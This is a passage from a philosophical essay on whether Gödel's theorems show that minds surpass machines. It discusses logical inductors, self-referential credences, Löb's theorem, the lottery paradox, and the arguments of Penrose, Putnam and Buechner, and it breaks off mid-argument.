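Choose a fraction p between 0 and 1, such as 0.8. Gödel's device for self-reference gives a sentence X_n for each day n such that

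PA proves: X_n if and only if the credence in X_n on day n is below p.

Suppose that on day n the inductor were certain of the exact value of its credence in X_n and inferred from it whether X_n is true. If the value were below 0.8, the inductor would be certain that X_n is true, and its credence would be 1. If the value were 0.8 or more, it would be certain that X_n is false, and its credence would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the inductor cannot know its exact credence in X_n on day n.

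Let X_n be the sentence that says the inductor's credence in X_n on day n is below 0.8. That credence converges to 0.8 as n grows. If it were below 0.79 on infinitely many days, X_n would be true on all of them, and a trader could keep buying shares for less than 79 cents that later pay $1. If it were above 0.81 on infinitely many days, X_n would be false on all of them, and a trader could keep selling worthless shares for more than 81 cents. The same argument works for any distance from 0.8, however small.

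A trader might still try to profit from the tiny difference that remains, since a share priced at 79.99 cents will pay $1 and one priced at 80.01 cents will pay nothing. But the definition requires the amount a trader buys or sells to change continuously with the price. A trader who buys at 79 cents and sells at 81 must therefore do neither at some price in between. The algorithm looks for such prices for all sentences at once, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that they exist.

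Someone who bought one share in X_n every day for about 80 cents would gain 20 cents when the sentence was true and lose 80 when it was false, so she would break even if four out of five sentences were true. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the proportion of sentences so far that are true keeps returning to within any chosen distance of 0.8.

Unlike a Gödel sentence, X_n is decidable in PA. It concerns a finite calculation, so PA proves or refutes it, and the inductor's credence in it later moves to 1 or 0. Even on day n, for large n, the inductor is nearly certain that its credence in X_n lies between 0.79 and 0.81, and is uncertain only about which side of 0.8 it falls on. Its credence that the value is below 0.8 is also about 0.8, because that claim is X_n itself.

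People would have the same difficulty. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that your credence in this very claim will be below 80 per cent at exactly 10 a.m. tomorrow. If you were confident at that time that the claim was true, or that it was false, you would be wrong. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) uses a similar example, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%", and calls it a Whitely sentence. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley had replied to Lucas in 1962 with a sentence that Lucas could not consistently assert.

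An anti-mechanist could correctly reply that she can calculate the inductor's credence for day n and see whether X_n is true, which the inductor cannot do on that day. But another program with a faster computer could do this too, as could the same inductor on a later day. The friend with the scanner has the same advantage over you. This advantage comes from not being the subject of the sentence, so it doesn't distinguish minds from machines.

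### Caie's case for incoherent credences

Michael Caie argued in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) that sentences of this kind can make it rational to have incoherent credences. Let X be the sentence "my credence in X is below 0.5", and let the inaccuracy of a credence be its squared distance from 1 if the sentence is true and from 0 if it is false. With a credence of 0.5 in both X and its negation, X is false, and the total inaccuracy is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. No coherent pair of credences has a lower total. Raising the credence in the negation to 1 leaves X false but reduces the total to 0.25 + 0 = 0.25. Caie concluded that if rationality requires pursuing accuracy, rational agents must sometimes have credences that break the laws of probability.

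The inductor's credences in X_n and its negation both approach 0.5 instead. If they stayed near 0.5 and 1, a trader could sell a share in each for a total of about $1.50 every day and pay out only $1. Caie's standard differs because it takes into account how a credence affects the truth of the sentence, whereas a trader responds to the price on offer and cannot choose it.

Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, proposes that a rational agent should suspend judgment about such a sentence. A system that must assign a number to every sentence can't easily express this, and a credence of 0.5 is not obviously the same as suspended judgment. These disagreements about what rationality requires don't help the anti-mechanist, since a program could assign Caie's incoherent credences, or decline to give a number, as easily as a person could.

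### A coherent probability that almost knows itself

Three years before *Logical Induction*, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had asked whether a single set of credences could be both coherent and accurate about itself. Their paper is called *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. They add a symbol P to a language, to stand for the credences in all its sentences, including those that contain P. Exact self-knowledge would require that, for every sentence s and all fractions a and b,

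a < P(s) < b if and only if P("a < P(s) < b") = 1.

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why this fails. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 1". The requirement implies that P(G) is below 1 if and only if P("P(G) is below 1") = 1, which means if and only if P(G) = 1. The authors therefore keep only one direction:

if a < P(s) < b, then P("a < P(s) < b") = 1.

If P(s) is 0.7, an agent whose credences satisfy this weaker principle is certain that P(s) lies between 0.69999 and 0.70001, but not necessarily that it is exactly 0.7. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a coauthor calls this a modest limitation and adds that he never relies on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when writing code either.

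The proof that such credences exist starts with any coherent credences Q and collects all the coherent credences that assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < Q(s) < b", written with the symbol P in place of Q. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some credences P belong to their own collection. The proof gives no method for finding them, and no program could compute them, because they are coherent over a theory that includes arithmetic. The inductor is computable because its credences don't have to be coherent on any given day.

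The weaker principle holds for every sentence, but P cannot be certain of the general statement that it does. A later forum post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle*, shows that P must give credence 0 to the statement that it is coherent and satisfies the principle, although it can be certain of its coherence alone. The sentence G shows why. If P(G) were below 1, then by the weaker principle P would give credence 1 to "P(G) is below 1", which is G itself. So P(G) must be 1. This argument assumes that P is coherent and satisfies the principle, so those two assumptions together imply that G is false. But since P(G) is 1, "G is false" has credence 0, and a coherent reasoner cannot give the assumptions a higher credence than something they imply.

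P therefore assigns credence 1 to a falsehood, since G is the claim that P(G) is below 1. The error is smaller than any positive fraction, because P also assigns credence 1 to the claims that P(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. This violates Gaifman's condition, because every claim "P(G) is above 1 − 1/n" has credence 1 while the claim that they all hold has credence 0. According to *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, all coherent credences that satisfy the principle assign their entire probability to interpretations of arithmetic with additional, non-standard numbers.

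Self-reference doesn't force this kind of false certainty on an inductor's daily credences. For the sentence "my credence in this sentence today is below 1", credences that approach 1 from below are right every day. For X_n, a credence near 0.8 leaves the inductor unsure about a very small difference, without committing it to either answer.

### Löb's theorem and trust in later credences

According to Yudkowsky, the purpose of the 2013 work was to get around an obstacle for AI systems that build their successors. If a system accepts a successor only after proving that the successor's mathematics is sound, it has to choose one with weaker mathematics than its own. The obstacle comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955:

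If PA proves "if PA proves s, then s", then PA proves s.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves s, then s", and add the negation of s to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that PA does not prove s. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because the enlarged theory is inconsistent exactly when PA proves s. By Gödel's second theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, so PA proves s.

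PA can therefore prove "if PA proves s, then s" only when it can already prove s. Sentences of this form are examples of reflection principles, which logicians can add to PA as new axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* explains. Löb's theorem then applies to the stronger theory.

Löb's theorem also limits the inductor's trust in PA. If PA does not prove s, it does not prove "if PA proves s, then s" either. The inductor's credence in any sentence that PA does not prove converges to a value below 1, so the inductor never becomes certain that PA is reliable about s. When s is "0 = 1", the sentence "if PA proves s, then s" is equivalent to Con(PA).

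A logical inductor trusts its later credences on average, and this trust doesn't require PA to prove that they are right. Let f be a rule that assigns to each day n a later day f(n), and suppose a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). For any efficiently listable series of sentences s_1, s_2, ..., the inductor's credence in s_n on day n equals the credence it then expects to have in s_n on day f(n), up to an error that approaches 0 as n grows. If it assigns equal probability to later credences of 0.9 and 0.3, its credence today should be about 0.6.

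A further theorem, on self-trust, is roughly that the credence in s_n today, given that the later credence in s_n is above p, is at least p. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, motivate it with the idea that someone thinking about a hard problem should expect her later beliefs about it to be more accurate. The exact version replaces "above p" by a weight w, which is 0 if the later credence is p or lower, 1 if it exceeds p by at least a margin d, and rises evenly in between. The threshold p and the positive margin d may vary from day to day, as long as efficient rules produce them. On day n, up to an error that approaches 0,

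expected value of (w if s_n is true, otherwise 0) ≥ p × expected value of w.

Suppose p is 0.95, and the inductor assigns credence 0.2 to its later credence being clearly above 0.95 and almost none to its falling within the margin. Then its credence that both this will happen and s_n is true must be at least about 0.19. The theorem is of little use for later credences that the inductor considers nearly impossible, because the error may then be as large as the quantities being compared.

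The weight must be gradual because of sentences such as Y_n, "my credence in Y_n on day f(n) is below 0.5". Y_n is false if the later credence is 0.5 or more, yet a sharp rule would require the inductor to give Y_n a credence of at least 0.5 on that condition. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the inductor's credence in Y_n is very low given that its later credence is exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 given only that its later credence is extremely close to 0.5. The inductor can trust its later credences in general and still disagree with them about a sentence that refers to them.

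A mathematician has much the same kind of confidence in her future work. She expects most of what she proves next year to be correct but also expects to find some mistakes.

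## A machine that reports only what it is nearly sure of

Mathematicians expect to make some mistakes, but they still publish their theorems as true. A machine that only assigns credences does not report any sentence as true, and the probabilistic reply relies on this to argue that Gödel's theorem does not apply to the machine. But anyone can attach a printer to it. Suppose the machine computes new credences every day, and the printer lists every sentence whose credence ever reaches 0.99. A sentence stays on the list even if its credence later falls.

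A program can list these reports, so it can also list everything that follows from them. A lemma by the logician William Craig, which Chalmers mentions in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, turns the list into a formal system by supplying axioms that a program can check. If s is the nth report, the corresponding axiom is "s and s and … and s", with n copies of s. To check such a sentence, a program counts the copies, waits for the nth report, and sees whether it is s. A logical inductor's credence in each axiom of PA approaches 1, so its reports eventually include all of them. If the reports are also consistent, Gödel's theorem applies to them, whether the machine labels them "proved" or "99 per cent likely". A more cautious machine could report only sentences whose credence approaches 1, but for an inductor those are just the theorems of PA.

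### A hundred claims about two digits of π

The reports may well be inconsistent. Some places in the decimal expansion of π are so remote that nobody can calculate the digits there. The two digits starting at such a place form one of 100 possible pairs, from 00 to 99. A reasoner with no information about them gives each pair a credence of 0.01, and therefore a credence of 0.99 to each of the claims "the pair is not 00", "the pair is not 01" and so on. The machine reports all 100 claims. PA proves that the pair is one of the 100, so PA and the reports together imply a contradiction.

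If the machine's credences are slightly uneven, a few of the claims may fall just short of 0.99. Using three digits solves this, because it gives 1,000 claims with credences of about 0.999. Raising the threshold doesn't help the machine, because we can use more digits. For a threshold of 0.999999, seven digits give ten million claims with credences of about 0.9999999.

In 1961, the philosopher Henry Kyburg described the same difficulty, now known as the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If that is high enough to accept that a ticket will lose, one should accept this about each ticket, while also accepting that one of them will win. Kyburg kept the threshold and gave up the rule that a person who accepts two claims should also accept their conjunction. Two claims that each have credence 0.99 may have a conjunction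 with credence only 0.98, and the conjunction of the 100 claims about π has credence 0.

Lucas's argument applies only to consistent systems, so it doesn't work against these reports. The reports are still useful because 99 of the 100 claims are true, and a machine with sensible credences won't report that 0 = 1 merely because this follows from the whole list. McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, makes the same point about programs in general. He imagines a program that answers every sentence P with "P and not P", and then changes it to give correct answers about whether the earth is flat. A contradiction on one topic doesn't commit a computer, any more than a person, to contradictions on every other topic.

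Lucas considered inconsistent machines and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes rather than set policies. He thought an inconsistent machine would affirm both a sentence and its negation. He did not allow for the machine with the printer, which reports the 100 claims as a matter of policy and may even know that they conflict. But if its credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it is never nearly sure of both. Similarly, people will say of any particular lottery ticket that it will lose, perhaps adding "almost certainly", but they don't conclude that nobody will win.

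A designer could make the machine withhold any report that contradicts earlier ones. It would then report the first 99 claims about π and omit the last, "the pair is not 99". Those 99 reports imply that the pair is 99, which the machine considers very unlikely, so consistency is a poor goal for such a list.

The published claims of mathematicians are probably inconsistent too. McDermott gives the example of Alfred Kempe, who published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. Percy Heawood found a mistake in it in 1890, and McDermott concludes that mathematicians were inconsistent for eleven years. The theorem is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976, but accepting Kempe's proof meant accepting a false claim about recolouring maps.

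### A sentence about the machine's confidence

The anti-mechanist doesn't need the whole list to be consistent. Gödel's device for self-reference gives a sentence S such that

PA proves: S if and only if the machine never gives S credence 0.99 or more.

If the machine ever gives S such a credence, S is false, and PA refutes it because a finite calculation verifies that the machine gave that credence. The machine has then been confidently wrong. If the machine never gives S such a credence, S is true but the machine never reports it. The construction requires only that a program computes the credences, which need not be coherent.

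Krajewski distinguishes the criticism that we may be inconsistent machines from the criticism that we may be consistent machines without knowing it. He concedes that a supporter of Lucas can object that the critics contradict each other, but replies that Lucas is wrong in both cases. Similarly, the machine either makes a mistake about S or never becomes nearly sure of a truth.

Neither outcome is very damaging. The machine that believes every Π1 sentence until it finds a counterexample will accept S immediately, then discover that S is false and drop it. A more cautious machine may settle on a credence of 0.98 in S, in which case S is true. Lucas wanted a truth that a person can see and the machine cannot, but here the person is at most slightly more confident of S than the machine is.

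Each day that the cautious machine's credence in S stays below 0.99 confirms another instance of S, but if this evidence raised the credence to 0.99, S would be false. The machine must therefore account for how its own confidence affects whether S is true, much as an inductor does with a sentence about its credence on a particular day.

An outsider has no such problem, but she still needs a reason to believe S. If the machine ever gave S a credence of 0.99 or more, S would be false and the machine would be confidently wrong about it. S is therefore equivalent to the claim that the machine will never be confidently wrong about S. PA proves this equivalence, and the machine can know it too. The outsider knows that S is true only if she knows that the machine will never make this mistake. If she bases her belief on the machine's record so far, the machine can keep the same record.

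Suppose she reads the program and finds that its designer capped every credence at 0.98. She can then prove S easily. But the machine could find this proof too, and only the cap would prevent it from reporting the result.

*Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (McCullough 1995) describes a person in a similar position. She has a "yes" button and a "no" button, and an experimenter asks her whether she will push the "no" button. Either button would give a wrong answer, so if she is committed to the truth she pushes neither. She then knows the correct answer is "no" but cannot give it. If she has lamps that respond directly to her beliefs instead of buttons, she is like the person whose friend has a brain scanner. She cannot even privately believe the correct answer without making it wrong, and thinking harder doesn't help.

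### The same sentence about a person

One can write a sentence like S about anybody, as Whiteley did about Lucas, so the anti-mechanist can't treat S as evidence of a defect peculiar to machines. McCullough proposes "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." In Moravec's *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995), a robot presents Penrose with another: "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." A version with credences is "Roger Penrose never gives this sentence credence 0.99 or more." Other people may become almost certain that this is true, but if Penrose did, it would be false.

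Replying to his critics, Penrose (1996) called it a travesty to express his argument this way. He compared these sentences to "This sentence is false", and said he was discussing methods that mathematicians share rather than one person's private algorithm. But the version with credences isn't paradoxical. If Penrose's credence always stays at 0.9, the sentence is true. It is less exact than S, because S is a sentence of arithmetic, while "credence" is vague when applied to a person.

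McCullough argues that science could remove the vagueness. If there is a mathematical theory of how the brain works, one can write a formula for "an idealised brain finds this sentence unassailable" and apply Gödel's construction to it. The construction works even if no program can compute what the formula describes. McCullough's example is set theory with every truth of arithmetic added as an axiom. No program can list its theorems, but a formula of set theory defines them, and this theory can't prove its own consistency either. Penrose accepts that such constructions apply far beyond computers. A mind that surpassed every machine would still have its own Gödel sentence if mathematics could describe that mind.

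Because Penrose emphasizes the whole community, there is also no outsider left to judge the sentence. If the sentence is "No reasoner ever gives this sentence credence 0.99 or more", anyone who is nearly sure of it makes it false.

### Penrose's unassailable claims

Penrose had already considered machines that make mistakes in *Shadows of the Mind*. His answer was to disregard what a robot merely believes strongly and consider only what it holds to be *unassailable* by its own standards. The robot marks these claims with a star, the symbol to which McDermott's title refers. The argument, which Penrose summarises in his reply and McDermott quotes in part, goes roughly as follows:

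1. A robot that matches a good mathematician makes mistakes, but it can correct them. Its starred claims are the ones that it considers established beyond correction.

2. If a false claim still gets a star, chance factors in the robot or its surroundings must be partly responsible. One can in principle simulate every possible combination of robot and surroundings, since there are finitely many, and keep only the claims on which the robots agree.

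3. Consider only starred claims about Π1 sentences, and only those up to some length c. There are finitely many of these, so sufficiently strict safeguards should eliminate every error.

4. The remaining claims and their consequences then form a sound formal system, which does not prove its own Gödel sentence.

5. If c is large enough, this Gödel sentence is itself shorter than c. Robots that know how they were built can work out the system and should trust it, so they should star the sentence. The sentence would then belong to the system, which is a contradiction. Penrose concludes that there can be no such robots.

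Surprisingly, a system's Gödel sentence can be short enough for the system to have covered it. McDermott explains this with a machine Q that answers questions of the form "does program p ever stop when given input d?" He assumes that, for questions up to length c, Q's answer is always correct if Q gives it in the first half of a time limit and does not withdraw it in the second half. For a community of mathematicians, he suggests 500 years to answer a question and another 500 to look for mistakes.

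A program R can ask Q every question up to length c, collect the lasting answers, and list their consequences. Given the text of a program, R stops if it finds the consequence "this program never stops when given its own text". Suppose R is given its own text. If it stopped, correct answers would imply that it never stops, which is a contradiction, so R never stops. But Q cannot have given a lasting answer about whether R stops, because "it never stops" would have made R stop, and "it stops" would be wrong.

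This requires that the question about R is no longer than c. R contains c only as a number and in the rule for the time limit, so its text grows very slowly as c increases. The question includes R's text twice, once as the program and once as the input. If R has 10,000 symbols plus the five digits of c = 30,000, the question has about 20,010 symbols, which is less than c. A machine with a table of correct answers to all questions up to length c would not contradict the result, because the table would make R's text much longer than c.

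### Whether anyone could find an error-free level

McDermott calls this part of Penrose's argument ingenious and accepts it. He objects that people cannot draw the conclusion that Q misses. They would first have to identify Q, which might have to simulate many mathematicians and a large part of their environment. They would then have to prove that Q never gives a wrong lasting answer, whatever chance events occur in the simulation. McDermott expects that nobody could ever rule out such errors in Q or in human mathematicians.

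A credence threshold that excludes every error usually exists. There are finitely many sentences up to length c, and in a limited time the machine assigns finitely many credences to the false ones. If all of these are below 1, any threshold above the highest excludes every error. But finding the highest requires knowing which sentences are false, and the threshold might also exclude most of the true sentences worth reporting.

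A computational procedure can remove the mistakes from a finite set, because a program can contain a table of all the false sentences up to length c. Penrose thinks that to escape the argument by appealing to errors, the mechanist needs something like a conspiracy that prevents any procedure from doing this. But the contradiction in the fifth step arises only if the robots also recognise that the procedure works, so the mechanist needs only that nobody can tell the right table from a slightly wrong one.

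Letting the robots vote would help if their errors were independent. If each of 101 robots has a 1 per cent chance of starring a particular falsehood, the chance that a majority does so is less than one in 10^70. But if their errors all come from the same mistaken idea in their training, the majority has the same 1 per cent chance of error as a single robot. Mathematicians also learn from the same books, and the contradiction in Frege's system wasn't a random slip that another logician would have avoided by working independently.

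Penrose replies that mathematical errors are correctable in principle, because mathematicians measure their work against an impersonal standard and, with enough time and perseverance, can normally tell whether an argument is correct. He warns that if our mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, the whole of science would collapse. Science does need mathematics to be very reliable, but mathematics can be that reliable if serious errors are rare and usually come to light, even if nobody can identify a set of claims and know that it will never need another correction.

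McDermott also complained that Penrose wants unassailability "to be both informal and guaranteed accurate." Penrose does want both, and he thinks no computation can achieve the combination. If mathematicians can guarantee that some rules are sound, he argues, they can also guarantee the Gödel sentence of those rules. In his view, believing a system's conclusions entails believing that the system is sound.

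The lottery paradox shows that this can fail for claims that are only nearly certain. Suppose a robot has made 1,000 starred claims for unrelated reasons, and has a credence of 0.999 in each. Its credence that all of them are true is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. It can therefore be nearly sure of each claim while thinking the list probably contains an error. PA is a better case for Penrose, because its theorems all rest on the same few principles, and someone nearly certain of the principles can be equally certain of all the theorems together. The starred claims of a large community of robots would come from many different lines of thought, as published mathematics does.

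### Being sure of one's own soundness

Penrose complains that most critics overlooked his central argument, which doesn't require anyone to inspect a list of claims. In this argument, a mathematician supposes that a system F contains everything that people can prove, which Penrose abbreviates as "I am F". Since she trusts mathematical proof, she concludes that if she is F, then F is sound. The system F′, which is F with "I am F" as an extra axiom, is then sound too, so its Gödel sentence must be true. She has derived this sentence from "I am F", so F′ should be able to derive it too. But F′ does not prove its own Gödel sentence, so she infers that she is not F, whatever F is.

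Chalmers found none of the obvious flaws of earlier Gödelian arguments in this one. With help from McCullough, he traced the contradiction to the mathematician's unassailable belief that she is consistent. Suppose that whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it, and that she knows she accepts the consequences of her beliefs. Let H be a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe H". She can reason as follows:

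1. If I believed H, I would believe that I believe it. I would also believe that I don't, because H is equivalent to that. So I would believe a contradiction.

2. I don't believe any contradiction. So I don't believe H.

3. That is what H states, so H is true.

She now believes H, and by the first step she also believes a contradiction. This reasoning works whether or not a program generates her beliefs. Chalmers concludes that Penrose should have rejected her certainty about her own consistency rather than the assumption that she is F.

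Penrose answers that a system can trust itself if it makes only a restricted kind of claim. He imagines a system B that asserts a Π1 sentence exactly when it is true, and asserts nothing else. B may privately reflect that all its assertions are true. Its version of H is not a Π1 sentence, so B never has to assert it. A system can therefore be certain of its own soundness without contradiction, as long as no program can imitate it. But Penrose defined B to be always right. To conclude that people resemble B, he would have to show that their unassailable claims about Π1 sentences contain no errors and that they can be certain of this. A record of correcting mistakes does not establish either.

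The restriction to Π1 sentences doesn't protect the machine with the printer, because S is one of them. Let E be the claim that the machine never gives a false Π1 sentence credence 0.99 or more. PA proves that E implies S, since confidence in S would be a mistake of exactly this kind. If the machine has taken this implication into account and never makes such a mistake, then

credence in E ≤ credence in S < 0.99.

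So a machine that is never confidently wrong about a Π1 sentence may be 98 per cent sure that it never is, but it cannot report this. It can report that it will never report "0 = 1". In Chalmers's derivation that report would amount to a claim of consistency, because his reasoner accepts all the consequences of her beliefs. The machine doesn't, so it can be certain that it will never report "0 = 1" and still expect some of its reports to be false.

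A person who reasons the same way about her own sentence must also give the claim that she is never confidently wrong a credence below the threshold. This will rarely trouble her. A mathematician who remembers withdrawing a published theorem, for example, already knows that she has been confidently wrong.

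## Putnam's machine, which knows its own rules of induction

A mathematician who withdraws a published theorem because it is false may still have been justified in believing it, if her evidence was good. Hilary Putnam tried to extend Gödel's argument from proof to this kind of justified belief. If he succeeded, his argument is a problem for the probabilistic reply, which claims that a machine can have good reasons to believe in its own consistency without a proof.

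Putnam had criticised Lucas's argument in 1960, and he was not defending it here. In the 1960s he introduced functionalism, the view that mental states are the computational states of a machine. He later gave up this view and explained why in *Representation and Reality* (1988).

### Every learning program misses a pattern

In his 1963 essay *"Degree of Confirmation" and Inductive Logic*, Putnam criticised Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define a numerical measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He argued that no computable method of prediction can learn every pattern that a program can generate.

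The simplest version of the proof uses sequences of 0s and 1s. For any program that reads the digits so far and computes a credence that the next digit is 1, we can build a sequence that defeats it. The next digit is 0 if the program's credence in 1 is at least 0.5, and 1 if the credence is lower. Another program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and doing the opposite. But the predictor never gives the digit that comes next a credence above 0.5, however many digits it reads.

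Laplace's rule of succession is a good example. After n digits, of which k were 1s, its credence that the next digit is 1 is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

Before any digits this is 1/2, so the sequence starts with 0. The credence falls to 1/3, so the next digit is 1. That brings the credence back to 2/4, so the next digit is 0, and the sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. The pattern is obvious after ten digits, but the credences never reflect it because Laplace's rule only counts the 1s.

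A designer can also make the machine look for alternation. The improved machine learns this sequence but misses another, which is usually harder to spot. A method that gave every computable sequence some credence at the start would eventually learn all of them. But no program can carry out that method, because the same construction would produce a computable sequence that the program fails to learn.

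An anti-mechanist would have to show that people can learn every computable pattern, and nobody has given a reason to think they can. Someone with a brain scanner could defeat a person in the same way, by always writing the digit the person did not expect. If no program can imitate the person, the resulting sequence might not be computable, so her failure to predict it would not prove that she misses a computable pattern, but neither would it be evidence that she can learn them all.

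Putnam also described a method that does better when it is given hypotheses. It adopts the first proposed hypothesis that the data have not refuted, and moves to the next when that one fails. If anyone ever proposes the right hypothesis, the method will eventually settle on it. A machine can follow this method too, if it gets its hypotheses from somewhere.

### Proving that human proofs are sound

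*Representation and Reality* applies a diagonal argument to mathematical proof. Buechner (2020), in *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments*, explains how it works. Suppose that a program P captures everything mathematicians can prove. Some of their theorems state that a certain computer program gives a number for every input. Let f1, f2, f3 and so on be the programs for which P proves this, and define

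d(n) = f_n(n) + 1.

If P is sound, every program on the list gives a number for every input, so a program can compute d for every input too. Anyone who could prove that P is sound could therefore prove that the program for d gives a number for every input. That program would then be on the list, say as f_j. But then d(j) = f_j(j) + 1 = d(j) + 1, which is impossible. So if P is sound and captures all human proofs, no human can prove that P is sound.

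This is much the same limit as in Gödel's second theorem, and it doesn't rule out good evidence for P. A cognitive scientist might support P with experiments, as a physicist supports a theory. Putnam had already tried to deal with this possibility in *Reflexive reflections* (1985).

### A sentence about what one is justified in believing

Now let P describe when a person is justified in accepting a sentence, given any body of evidence. P covers induction as well as proof. It also describes how people ought to reason, so it leaves out their slips. Putnam adapted a paradox about knowledge that David Kaplan and Richard Montague had published in 1960. Gödel's device for self-reference gives a mathematical sentence CL (for "Computational Liar") such that

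CL is true if and only if there is no evidence on which P accepts CL.

If P assigns degrees of confirmation instead of accepting sentences, Putnam replaces acceptance with a degree above 0.5.

If P accepts CL on some evidence, then CL is false. If P accepts the negation of CL, then either the negation is false, or P accepts CL on some other evidence and CL is false. So P cannot accept either CL or its negation without accepting a mathematical falsehood on some evidence.

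Putnam adds as a condition of adequacy that nobody is justified in accepting P as the correct account of justified belief unless she is also justified in believing that P never accepts CL. The condition is reasonable, because it would be strange for a standard of justified belief to accept a sentence when doing so refutes it. If P accepted CL on some evidence, anyone could run P on that evidence, see the result and conclude that CL is false.

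The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P is the correct and complete account of justified belief, and that someone is justified in accepting it as such.

2. By the condition of adequacy, she is justified in believing that P never accepts CL.

3. That belief amounts to CL, so she is justified in accepting CL.

4. P covers every case of justified acceptance, so P accepts CL on her evidence.

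5. CL is therefore false, and P does what she was justified in believing it never does. She can work this out herself, so she is committed to a contradiction.

Putnam concludes that if P is the correct and complete account, nobody can be justified in believing that it is.

Putnam's conclusion is about what people can justifiably believe about themselves, and it does not rule out that people are machines. A person's reasoning might follow P exactly, and she might even suspect that it does. Buechner points out that Putnam neither claims that people can do something no machine can nor assumes that P is short enough for anyone to read. Penrose's argument depends on both the claim and the assumption.

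The conclusion also applies beyond machines. Putnam says that P need not be computable, as long as it can be defined mathematically. A mind that surpassed every computer would therefore face the same difficulty if its standards of justification could be defined mathematically. So an anti-mechanist can't use the argument to show that the mind is better off than a machine.

Putnam later treated the question of mechanism as open. In *The Project of Artificial Intelligence*, one of his Gifford Lectures, he sees no principled reason why people must be representable as Turing machines, and says there is no a priori answer to whether such a representation would be illuminating. He concentrates on how hard it is to state the rules of induction, using an example from Nelson Goodman. As far as Putnam knows, nobody who has entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. Everyone rejects the inference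 that an Inuit speaker from Alaska would forget the language on walking in, but it is hard to write a rule that excludes this inference and keeps the good ones.

Programs that learn from large amounts of text now avoid such mistakes, even though nobody wrote the rule. So a reasoner can have sensible standards that nobody can state. The 1985 argument is about someone who has a full statement of her standards and wonders whether to believe it.

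### Buechner's reply and its limits

Buechner has defended functionalism against Putnam since his book *Gödel, Putnam, and functionalism* (2008). He mainly replies that Gödel's theorems rule out only proving one's own consistency with mathematical certainty. People might establish the consistency of their own program with less certainty, through statistical evidence or philosophical reflection, and then a machine might too. In *Are the Gödel incompleteness theorems limitative results for the neurosciences?* (2009), he argues that the neurosciences may well avoid the limits that people derive from the theorems.

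He takes the idea from the logician Georg Kreisel, who asked in 1972 whether non-mathematical evidence could show that a formal system is sound. Kreisel called the statistical version a sham. Logicians have hardly any experience of establishing soundness by induction, so they don't know which statistical principles to use. They would also need evidence about the entire system, not just the part that people have used. In Kreisel's view, logicians trust the system of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* because they reflect on what its terms mean. Buechner notes that a program may or may not be able to reflect in this way. If it can't, people differ from machines, but not because of Gödel's theorem.

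Penrose has more recently written that mathematicians have to trust a system they cannot prove consistent. Buechner replies that Penrose would then have to show that machines cannot trust anything. A logical inductor already expects its later credences to be reliable without proving that they are, though one could dispute whether this is trust in Penrose's sense.

Buechner adds the phrase "mathematical certainty" to the theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, the second theorem concerns what one can derive in a particular formal system. It isn't about how certain anyone is. ZFC proves Con(PA), so someone certain of ZFC's axioms could be just as certain of Con(PA). Buechner therefore isn't justified in inferring that nobody can know Con(PA) with mathematical certainty. His reply still holds, because a theorem about derivations doesn't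 rule out a reasonable belief.

The reply works well against the argument about provable soundness. That argument shows that mathematicians cannot prove P sound, and Buechner is right that it is unreasonable to expect cognitive science to prove its theories with mathematical certainty. But the reply doesn't answer *Reflexive reflections*, where Putnam asks only whether someone is justified in accepting P. He allows acceptance to mean a degree of confirmation just above 0.5, so his argument covers beliefs that are far from certain.

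Buechner recognises this and raises further objections. One is that arithmetic may be unable to express "is justified", in which case Gödel's device would not produce CL. This isn't much help to a mechanist, because if P is a program, then "P accepts this sentence on this evidence" describes a calculation, and arithmetic can express any calculation. A mechanist who claims that some program describes all our reasoning can't easily doubt that a program can capture justification, though others can.

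In 1988 Putnam extends the argument to every method of inquiry, including general intelligence and the interpretation of other people. Buechner objects that if Gödel's theorems applied to all methods, no method could establish its own consistency. Every method might then be inconsistent, so nobody would be justified in believing anything, including Gödel's theorems. He regards this as absurd and infers that the theorems don't apply to some methods. But his inference assumes that a method can justify a belief only if someone can prove the method consistent, and his own main reply rejects that assumption.

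He also thinks that Putnam's side would have to check infinitely many possible methods, one by one, to show that none establishes the consistency of P. But mathematicians prove general claims about infinitely many things without checking each one, and Gödel's device works for every method that arithmetic can define.

### Standards that sometimes justify a falsehood

The weak point in Putnam's argument is the condition of adequacy, and credences make it easier to see why. Let R be the claim that P is the correct account of justified belief, and let D be the claim that correct standards never justify accepting CL on any evidence. Together R and D imply CL. If a person's credences obey the laws of probability for these few sentences, then

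credence in R + credence in D − 1 ≤ credence in CL.

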